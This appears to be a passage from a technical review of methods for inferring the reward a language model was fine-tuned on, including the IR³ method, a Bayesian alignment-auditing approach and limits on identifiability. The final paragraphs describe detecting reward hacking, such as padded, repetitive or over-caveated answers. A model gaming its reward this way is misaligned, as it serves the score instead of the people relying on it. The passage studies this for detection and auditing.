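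Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, infer the reward by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original. If fine-tuning found the best trade-off between score and penalty, the two models' probabilities of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$ satisfy

$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y|x)} + \alpha\log Z(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is a number that makes the fine-tuned model's probabilities add up to one. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a long answer from 10% to 30% and lowers that of a short one from 40% to 20%. With $\alpha = 1$, the long answer's reward is $\log 3 - \log 0.5 = 1.79$ higher. An observer who looked only at the fine-tuned model and assumed softmax choice would put the difference at $\log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41$.

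Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick the fine-tuned model's response out of a set with four responses from the original model. The network gives each response a reward, and the probability of picking it is a softmax over these rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. They prove that, for the same reason, the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. We can therefore infer how much better one answer to a question is than another, but not which question the model would prefer to face. The proof sets $\alpha$ to 1, so the scale of the reward is again an assumption.

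The unknown constants cause no problem when a model answers a single prompt that someone else chose. They matter more for an agent, because its actions, such as moving to a new square or opening a web page, partly determine its next prompt. The constants then play the same role as the undetermined state values in Section 3.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on models that they had fine-tuned with five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better in 84% to 88% of cases. This is much more convincing than the grid results, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew how the models had been trained, could sample from the original model, and used about 50,000 comparisons. The method also recovers only what fine-tuning changed. If the original model was already polite and fine-tuning did not change that, the method assigns no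 extra reward to politeness, however consistently polite the model is.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. They compare a model trained to avoid toxic language with the original, starting from a broad distribution over reward weights that narrows as they add comparisons. If the distribution stays wide, many rewards still fit. A narrow distribution is harder to interpret because Bou and colleagues fix the temperature and the list of features in advance, so its width doesn't include uncertainty about either. *Learning from Failures* (2025) claims that giving extra weight to failures shrinks the set of rewards that fit, but this too depends on the assumed behavioural model.

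To detect reward hacking, Beigi and colleagues split their inferred reward into many features and look for those that contribute unusually heavily to responses already labelled as hacked. For overlong answers, these included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. A score based on these features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward model's score. The features come from the network trained to represent the reward, so they don't show how the language model produces its answers.

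The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, which makes it less useful against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. Someone also has to judge what counts as a hack when labelling the examples, because the behaviour alone doesn't show this. A reward for long answers, for instance, fits both a model that exploits a flaw in its training and one whose developers wanted thorough answers.
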